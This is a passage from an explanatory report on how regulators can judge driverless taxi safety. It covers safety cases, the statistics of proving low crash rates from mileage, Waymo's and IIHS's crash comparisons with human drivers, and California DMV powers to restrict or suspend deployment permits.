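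A driverless taxi company could become complacent as the Nimrod's operators did, because a long record of safe driving makes it tempting to treat the remaining hazards as theoretical. An examiner can look for this by counting the open hazards and asking who decided that each could wait.

### Can the DMV check a safety case?

Some companies worried that the outside experts the DMV may consult would leak confidential information. The DMV replied that the experts' contracts would forbid it, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. It is unclear how many people at the DMV review safety cases, how many of them are engineers, or whether the department has hired any outside experts yet. Independent experts may be hard to find, because many people with the right experience have worked for Waymo or one of its rivals.

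After approval, the California DMV also plans to rely on companies' regular reports and its own requests for information. This reduces the burden on the first review but helps only once the cars are carrying passengers.

A small team could not recheck a whole safety case, but it could examine a few claims thoroughly. For the unmarked crossing, the DMV could ask for records of every failed encounter, the results for children and for people in wheelchairs, and proof that the simulation matches what the sensors record at night. It could also write its own test situations and not reveal them in advance. If the company's answers were poor, the examiners would have reason to look more closely at the rest of the case.

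Outsiders can do little of this checking. When a member of a mailing list for safety engineers asked whether Waymo had a public safety case that someone outside the company had verified, Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*, replied that he did not know. Waymo has published papers on how it builds its safety case, but they do not include the case itself. Companies have some good reasons to keep a complete safety case secret, since it could reveal trade secrets and weaknesses that an attacker could use.

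Researchers have published a complete safety case for SMIRK, an experimental program that brakes for pedestrians and is much simpler than a driverless taxi (cited in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, 2026). Its developers tested it in a simulator. Anyone can check the safety case for mistakes. A taxi company could hardly publish that much detail, but it could publish its claims and the limitations it has found, and show the sensitive evidence only to the regulator.

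### Dangers nobody has thought of

A safety case can address only the hazards its authors know about. Under its ninth criterion, Waymo deals with this partly by tracking how often engineers discover new situations that could cause serious injury. If discoveries become rarer as the cars drive more, fewer unknown hazards probably remain.

A formula that I. J. Good developed from Alan Turing's wartime work gives a rough estimate. If engineers have recorded *N* serious conflicts, and *n*₁ types of conflict have occurred exactly once, then

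chance that the next conflict is of a new type ≈ *n*₁ ÷ *N*.

With 2,000 conflicts and 20 types seen only once, the chance that the next conflict will be of a new type is about 1%. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so a new city or the first snowfall would make it unreliable. It also doesn't measure how much harm a new type of conflict would do.

Waymo's other precaution is to limit a new release and watch it closely. Suppose the software has an unknown flaw that causes one serious crash every 5 million miles, on average. If the release is capped at 500,000 miles before the next review, the flaw has only about a 10% chance of causing a crash in that time. The cap limits the harm, but it also means the company will probably raise the cap without knowing about the flaw, unless the flaw also produces near misses that somebody notices.

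## How many miles would show that a driverless taxi is safe?

A clean driving record is strong evidence of safety only if a worse car would probably have crashed over the same distance.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car crashes at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. The number of crashes in *m* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The chance of no crashes in those miles is e^(−λ*m*).

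A bad car can have a lucky run, so a clean record does not prove that λ is zero. It does set a limit, which is the rate at which a run this lucky would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λ*m*) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ *m* ≈ 3 ÷ *m*

If a car drives *m* miles without a crash, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its crash rate at about 3 ÷ *m* per mile, at 95% confidence. This means that a car with a rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this car is safe.

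California requires 50,000 test miles at each stage for most cars. If a car completes them without an injury crash, the upper limit on its rate is 60 injury crashes per million miles. That is about 16 times the human rate of 3.77 that Waymo reports for the areas it serves. A car ten times as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without an injury crash, while one fifty times as dangerous would have almost no chance. The legal minimum can therefore reveal gross faults but not show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence, because a safety driver may have prevented crashes.

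### Why deaths take so many miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied this calculation to deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' rate is no higher, a company would have to drive about

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. The confidence level makes a large difference. At 50%, which carmakers sometimes use for components, the distance falls to 64 million miles, while at 99% it rises to 422 million.

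Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. But the 275 million figure applies only if there have been no deaths, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to test its death rate.

A company that wants to show an improvement over human drivers usually needs far more miles. Suppose its cars' true death rate, λ₁, is 20% below the human rate, λ₀. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

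miles = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The 1.645 means that a car no better than human drivers has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 gives the better car an 80% chance of passing. The result is about 11 billion miles. Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the distance, so detecting an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
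|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures, from Kalra and Paddock, are discouraging partly because they assume an improvement of only 20%. A fleet that would cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need about 580 million miles to show that it is safer, according to an exact Poisson calculation. Human drivers would cause an average of 6.3 deaths over that distance. The fleet would pass if it caused no more than two, which would happen 87% of the time.

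### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Injury crashes are common enough for a much smaller fleet to produce a useful comparison. Suppose human drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and a driverless fleet has 8 in 5 million miles. Human drivers would average 20 over the same distance, so the fleet's crash rate is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 times the human rate.

Eight crashes is a small count, so chance may have pushed it above or below the fleet's long-run average. A fleet that averaged 3.45 crashes per 5 million miles would have 8 or more only 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 15.76 would have 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 20 gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.17 to 0.79. The fleet is very probably safer than human drivers on this measure, but the improvement could be anywhere from 21% to 83%.

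The same 5 million miles provide almost no evidence about the death rate. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause an average of about 0.05 deaths over that distance, so they would have a 95% chance of causing none. A fleet that drove that far without causing a death could still have a death rate 55 times the human one.

The interval of 0.17 to 0.79 treats the benchmark of 4 as exactly known. Random error in the benchmark matters little, because human drivers cover so many miles. Waymo tested this on its own record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark was based on more than 100 million miles, adding more human miles hardly changed the resulting interval.

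However, adding more miles of human driving does not correct a biased benchmark. Waymo raises the police figures for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. If the benchmark of 4 per million miles includes this adjustment, the police recorded only 2.7. Without the adjustment, the ratio would be 0.59, with an interval of 0.25 to 1.16, so the fleet would no longer be clearly safer than human drivers. The adjustment is reasonable, but it is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by place.

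The benchmark also changes over time. According to Kalra and Paddock, the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles.

### Easy miles, linked crashes and lucky stopping points

Test miles are good evidence of a car's safety only in similar driving. Suppose a car has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on quiet streets and 5 per million downtown. If 5% of its test miles are downtown, its overall rate is about 0.7. If 30% of the paid service's miles are then downtown, the rate rises to about 1.9, even though the car drives the same way.

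A company can also test mostly on difficult streets and correct for this afterwards, which statisticians call importance sampling. If a type of junction makes up 20% of the test miles but only 2% of the service's miles, each crash there gets a weight of one tenth. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found no study that had measured how much testing this method saves on real roads. One difficulty is that a route involves too many features, such as weather, traffic and road layout, for the weights to be reliable.

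The Poisson calculation also assumes that crashes are independent, but one fault can cause several. If ten cars crash in one afternoon because they misread the same new road sign, those crashes are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Suppose the fleet's 8 crashes were 4 pairs, each with a single cause. There would be only 4 independent events, and the interval would widen to about 0.11 to 1.02.

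A company can mislead itself, or a regulator, by choosing when to stop counting. A car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark has a 5% chance of passing the zero-crash test. If the company restarts the count after each failure without fixing anything, the car has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test and stopping when it passes has the same effect.

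Sequential tests allow a company to check after every mile. The company keeps a running score, called an e-value, that compares two possible crash rates. To compare the benchmark of 4 per million miles with a better rate of 2, after *k* crashes in *m* million miles, the score is

*E* = (2 ÷ 4)^*k* × e^((4 − 2)*m*)

If a fleet passes only when *E* reaches 20, a fleet no better than the benchmark has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the company checks the results. A fleet with no crashes passes after 1.5 million miles, and each crash adds about 350,000 miles to that requirement. The fleet with 8 crashes in 5 million miles passes, with an *E* of 86.

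This flexibility requires more miles than the ordinary zero-crash test, which would take only 750,000. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of sequential testing is that one crash doesn't force the company to start again. The company must choose the better rate in advance. If it chose 3.8 instead of 2, even a car that never crashed would need 15 million miles. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) develops similar methods for rates that vary over time, as crash rates do between day and night.

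### Counting what the company already knows

The rule of three uses only the miles driven, but every company has other reasons to think a car is safe before putting it on the road. Bayesian statistics combines those reasons with the driving record. It starts with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible crash rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

The difficulty is justifying a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. An assessor states only a probability θ that the car meets a demanding engineering goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the least favourable answer. Roughly, that prior puts the rest of the probability just above the limit λ that the company wants to rule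 out. After *m* miles without a death,

confidence ≈ θ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ*m*)]

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a driverless car is at least as safe as human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

The method makes prior beliefs explicit, but someone still has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come partly from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these more thoroughly than a neural network. A researcher who had worked on the method wrote in a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

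A single death can erase this advantage. To show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the assessor who started 90% sure would need 3.9 billion miles, while one who started by treating every rate as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. A death would be very surprising if the car were 100 times safer than a human driver, so it counts heavily against the belief that had reduced the number of miles needed.

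#### After a software update

Strictly speaking, test miles are evidence only about the version of the software that drove them. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can change its behaviour considerably. But if miles driven by earlier versions didn't count at all, a company that often updates its software could never collect enough.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much a new version can rely on miles driven by the old one. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, which was enough for the assessor who was 90% sure of the engineering goal. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, it needs 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor had direct reasons to trust the old version but has only an uncertain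 comparison to support the new one. A company that wants to reuse old miles therefore needs good evidence that an update did not make the system worse.

Waymo combines the miles of all its software releases in its public comparison with human drivers, because separating them by release would leave too few crashes in each group. This is sensible for measuring the service's overall effect, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has had 70 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and a new release doubles the rate. Over its first 5 million miles, the new release would average 7 crashes instead of 3.5, but the combined rate would rise only from 0.70 to 0.73 per million miles. Even 7 crashes in the new release's own record would not prove it was worse, since a release with the old crash rate would have 7 or more about one time in fifteen.

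#### In a new city or season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the habit of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. In its example, a car drives in the same city first in winter and then in summer, when difficult situations are less common. If an assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer, 1,000 winter situations without a failure could replace about 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether the car is more likely to fail in summer.

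That exchange rate depends on beliefs the researchers chose for illustration, so a regulator could not apply it to a real move from Phoenix to San Francisco. Moving to a city where driving is harder would also undermine the assumption that the new conditions are no worse.

Insurers use a related method called credibility weighting, which estimates the crash rate in a new city mainly from other cities' records at first, then gives the city's own record more weight as miles accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to Waymo's crash reports from four metropolitan areas. Its mileage is partly estimated, and the rate of reported crashes falls from 6.3 to 4.8 per million miles as the assumed total rises from 100 million to 130 million miles. Regulators could avoid that uncertainty by requiring companies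 to report miles for each city and software version.

### What can replace road miles?

#### Simulation

A simulator can produce millions of miles quickly and repeat a dangerous situation without hurting anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the route-planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

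The simulator gave the software the correct positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights, so the result excludes sensor errors. It shows that a simulator can estimate a crash rate, but not that the estimate would match the crash rate on real roads. Running more episodes reduces random error but does not correct unrealistic pedestrians or sensor images.

Another approach is to simulate separate scenarios and weight them by how often they occur. If a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 1,000 miles, and the simulated car hits one in 10,000 of these pedestrians, this scenario contributes one collision per 10 million miles. Adding up the rates for each scenario gives an overall collision rate if the list of scenarios is complete. Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for how complete it must be. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation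 in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls for a firmer statistical basis for this kind of testing.

Companies commonly replay recorded drives through new software, which is closer to reality. This works less well after the sensors change, because the old recordings do not contain what the new sensors would have detected. It also requires guesses about events that never happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after the car brakes does not prove that it needed to brake.

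Records can be too coarse to support a safety claim. If a log counts a warning system's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

#### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Fatal crashes are rare in any one fleet, but police files contain many involving human drivers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if its software had replaced one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

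Reconstructions of human crashes are useful evidence about situations known to kill people, but they cover only the crashes that humans had. Suppose software prevents 90% of the deaths that occur with human drivers, reducing the rate from 1.09 to 0.11 per 100 million miles, but has a new fault that kills one person every 100 million miles. The total would be 1.11, slightly worse than human driving, and the reconstructions might never reveal the fault.

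#### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a company can measure them sooner. Engineers record how close each near miss came to a collision, for example in seconds, and use extreme value theory to estimate how often crashes would happen.

Suppose a car comes within one second of a collision 200 times per million miles, and within half a second 20 times. The estimate is 2 collisions per million miles if the number falls tenfold again over the last half-second, or 4 if it falls only fivefold. The company has seen few or no collisions, so it cannot easily tell from its data which estimate is right.

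Betschinske and colleagues describe studies by Åsljung and others that applied the method to records of everyday driving. The estimates of collision rates agreed with traffic statistics and required far less driving than a zero-crash test, but they depended strongly on which measure of closeness the researchers used. This is more validation than most substitutes have had, but driverless cars may crash for different reasons than human drivers do. A car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all may have far fewer near misses before it crashes than a car that sees pedestrians but brakes late.

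#### Less serious crashes

A Bayesian model can also pool crashes of different severity, using a fleet's injury record to estimate its death rate. Suppose the injury record leads an analyst to expect 0.4 times as many deaths as human drivers cause, with considerable uncertainty (a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 10). After 5 million miles without a death, the estimate falls only to 0.398. It still depends almost entirely on the assumption that deaths fall in proportion to injuries, which would fail if the software prevented many minor collisions but sometimes failed to detect a person crossing a fast road.

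### Starting small

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed can fully replace road testing. A company therefore has to collect some of the evidence while its service is running, and it can limit the risk by expanding in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and others that bases each stage on a cautious prediction from the miles already driven.

In a simpler version, an assessor starts by treating every crash rate as equally likely. After *m* miles without an injury crash, the chance of driving another *d* miles without one is *m* ÷ (*m* + *d*). A fleet that drove its first million miles without an injury crash would have a 91% chance of driving the next 100,000 without one, but only a 50% chance of driving another million without one. Kalra and Paddock recommended that regulators begin with pilot programmes, review the results on a schedule,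 and change the safety requirements as evidence accumulates.

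## What does the crash record show so far?

Waymo is the only company running driverless taxis in the United States that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. Its own studies and an independent one found that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary city streets. The size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers calculate the human benchmark.

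### The federal crash reports

Most of the evidence comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report, from Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo from behind while it was waiting at a red light, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to the hospital with serious injuries. The public version omits the exact date and street names.

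NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects, so the order does not require companies to report miles driven. At first it covered any physical contact, however slight. One company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

An amended order took effect on 16 June 2025, with minimum damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. Any fall in reports since then may reflect the new thresholds rather than better driving. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, so the change affects those counts less. The amendment also removed the ZIP code from the form, which made it harder to compare crashes with local human driving, but the field returned in September 2025.

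### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, but a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. Counting crashes per mile would therefore make human drivers look safer than they do on Waymo's measure. In 2022, according to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

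Two adjustments follow. One gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, and the other is the correction for unreported crashes described earlier. If *w*ᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in area *i*, *r*ᵢ is the police-reported human rate there and *u* is the share of crashes that go unreported, then

benchmark = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …) ÷ (1 − *u*)

Suppose human drivers have 6 police-reported injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles downtown, their citywide rate is 2. If Waymo drives 60% of its miles downtown, the human rate weighted to match is 4, and adjusting for 32% of injury crashes going unreported raises it to 5.9. A fleet with 1 injury crash per million miles would be 50% below the citywide rate but 83% below the adjusted one.

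There are good reasons for both adjustments, but together they can triple the benchmark. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes only when it counts injuries of any severity, not when it counts serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The comparison may therefore be unfair to Waymo if its cars drive more at night than people do. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes two newer Waymo studies of how crash risk varies with time and place. A peer-reviewed journal has accepted both studies.

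### What Waymo's own figures show

Waymo's researchers published their main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and divides crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes of that type were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%).

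Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over that distance, according to Waymo's benchmark. The intervals are approximate and use the Poisson method described earlier.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
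| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist crash with an injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The figure for serious injuries is the least certain. Waymo confirms severity from police reports. If it cannot get a report in time, it marks the case "unknown" and leaves it out of the count. If six such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 84%.

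Waymo's remaining crashes differ in type from those of human drivers. Front-to-rear collisions account for 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark. Intersection collisions account for 8%, compared with 39% in the benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* studies the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. This approach requires no mileage data, but it cannot show how often a company crashes.

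### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. It removed the automated vehicles' crashes that a person would probably not have reported, rather than raising the crash figures for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes. All three researchers read the companies' descriptions of the crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the car.

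The federal file for July 2021 to December 2024 contained 977 separate incidents. The researchers excluded those that happened off public roads, happened under manual control or weren't real crashes, which left 736. They judged 159 of these to be definitely or possibly reportable. Driverless Waymos had 64 of the 159, in about 50 million miles of driving.

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
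|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Crashes with a known injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Hitting another car from behind | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Pedestrian crashes | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Cyclist crashes | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The sample included one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to confirm or contradict Waymo's large reductions for these groups. Another seven Waymo crashes involved an injury of unknown severity or possibly no injury. Counting all seven as injury crashes still puts Waymo's injury rate about 72% below the human rate.

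The overall result depends on how the researchers sorted the crashes. Before sorting, driverless Waymos had 372 crashes on the list, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate of police-reported crashes. The researchers judged 64 of those crashes reportable. Waymo's rate would have equaled the human rate if they had judged 203 reportable.

Teoh and colleagues also checked whether the federal reports mentioned police involvement. The reports did for 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes against the automated vehicles. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymos, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and the reduction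 would be 59% instead of 68%. Even the 59% figure may understate the reduction, because police may attend a minor robotaxi crash that two private drivers would have settled themselves.

The study is not completely independent of Waymo. The company supplied the mileage, and two of the researchers had helped Waymo staff write a checklist for studies of this kind. However, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to explain the whole difference. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

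### How much the benchmark matters

Waymo and IIHS use very different human injury rates for some cities. The table below compares Waymo's latest injury rate with both. All rates are per million miles.

| City | Waymo's rate | Human rate, Waymo's benchmark | Human rate, IIHS | Reduction, Waymo's benchmark | Reduction, IIHS rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 58% |
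| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% | 63% |

The last column is a deliberately strict test of Waymo, because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that a private driver might never report, while the IIHS human rate includes only crashes the police recorded. The periods also differ, since the IIHS data stop at the end of 2024. Even so, Waymo's injury rate is about half the human rate or less in every city.

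In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes is enough to explain most of the gap between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times the IIHS rate. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives most weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most.

Waymo's method is better suited to a city-centre taxi service, because a mile in a quiet suburb is not a fair comparison. But its overall figure depends heavily on this one calculation, because more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes in its benchmark come from the San Francisco Bay Area. Half or a third as many crashes as human drivers would still be a large safety benefit, so a regulator could accept that Waymo's cars crash less often without relying on the 82% figure.

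Professional drivers would be another useful comparison, but Waymo says no public data cover taxis and ride-hailing across a wide range of crash outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers, but it had data on only about a million driverless miles from Waymo. It found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers.

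### Newer cars and other objections

#### The age of the cars

The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo staff used liability insurance claims to test how much of Waymo's advantage comes from its newer cars. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively.

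These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average. The age of the car therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage on this measure. But liability claims mainly cover harm to other people, so they are a poor measure of how well a newer car protects its own passengers.

An earlier Swiss Re study, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. Waymo was involved in both studies, so neither is an independent check, but using insurance records avoids having to decide which minor crashes a person would have reported to the police.

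#### Crashes that other drivers cause

Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. In July 2026, for example, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and struck a Waymo carrying passengers (The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). Waymo still had to report the crash.

The human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong, so removing blameless crashes only from Waymo's total would give it an unfair advantage. It would also ignore a good driver's ability to avoid some collisions that others would otherwise cause.

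Using descriptions written by Waymo, Teoh and colleagues judged that the driverless Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of 64 reportable crashes. Swiss Re's claims data also provide evidence about responsibility, because a liability claim seeks payment from a company for harm it allegedly caused.

#### Cars with nobody inside

A human-driven car always carries at least one person who could be hurt, but a driverless taxi often travels empty. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. Property damage was the only known harm in 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one.

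Empty cars lower the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. But they do not explain most of the difference, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

Empty trips also add traffic, which IIHS warns could reduce or reverse the benefit to a city. At 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a taxi trip that replaces a bus trip may not replace any car miles, so the effect depends on how people would otherwise have travelled.

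#### Few freeway miles

The crash record so far gives a regulator good evidence about ordinary streets in a few mostly warm cities, but almost none about driving at 65 mph or in snow. Waymo compares only surface streets because it has driven too little on freeways for a useful comparison, and the IIHS study ended before the driverless cars it covered used freeways.

### Deaths

IIHS found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. On comparable streets, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

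At the same human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have one or none 2% of the time, and two or fewer 6% of the time. Waymo had at least two over that distance, so on this rough benchmark its record just misses the usual 5% standard for showing a lower rate than human drivers.

In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle hit the fallen rider.

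A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. Police said a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo did not appear to start the chain of events in any of the three crashes. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a safety driver at the wheel, so it was not a driverless taxi.

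### What other companies disclose

Researchers cannot analyse any other company's record in the same way. The federal order requires companies operating in the United States to report their crashes but not their miles, and most publish little or nothing about mileage.

| Company | Crashes in the IIHS sample, 2021–2024 | Definitely or possibly reportable | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | Mileage with a safety driver |
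| Cruise | 141 | 50 | Mileage comparable with Waymo's |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | Mileage comparable with Waymo's |

These totals include testing with safety drivers, so they can't be used to rank the companies by safety. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, mostly in San Francisco in 2023. The Cruise car was the main or possible main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo, but there were too few crashes to show a real difference. Zoox had no crashes that the federal file identifies as driverless, so the sample contains no evidence about how its cars perform without a driver.

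Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, after the period covered by the IIHS data. Its early miles were not driverless, because an employee rode in the front passenger seat and could intervene. Tesla also withheld the crash descriptions in its early reports to NHTSA as confidential, so researchers cannot judge whether a crash was worth reporting to the police or whether the taxi contributed to it.

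Other companies besides Tesla also withhold details. Nearly all the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had some text redacted, and a few were redacted completely. The researchers want NHTSA to forbid complete redaction and to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving.

Baidu's Apollo Go is even harder to assess. It operates mainly in China, where NHTSA's order does not apply. The ride totals that Baidu publishes don't measure crashes or distance driven, and a million long trips expose people to far more risk than a million short ones.

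## What happens when a permitted service fails on the road?

A driverless taxi can fail badly with little effect on its crash rate. It can drive through a work zone without hitting anyone, block a fire engine, or make a crash worse after the impact. Regulators therefore need to be able to limit or stop a service without relying on crash statistics.

### What regulators can do

#### Restricting or suspending a permit

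Under its April 2026 rules, the California DMV can restrict a deployment permit without suspending it. It can reduce the fleet, shrink the operational design domain, shorten the hours or require a person in the car. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", a restriction can take effect at once. To have the restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

Suspension and revocation go further and take the affected vehicles off the road. The DMV usually gives 30 days' written notice of either, for example when a company has ignored a request for information. It can act immediately on several grounds, including these:

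- the service poses an imminent hazard
- the company has misrepresented safety information
- the company has deployed automated functions that it left out of its application
- the automated driving system is subject to an open federal recall

A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate order, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV hears the case itself, as it does with a refused application, so the company must first persuade the department that issued the order.

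#### Police notices and emergency zones

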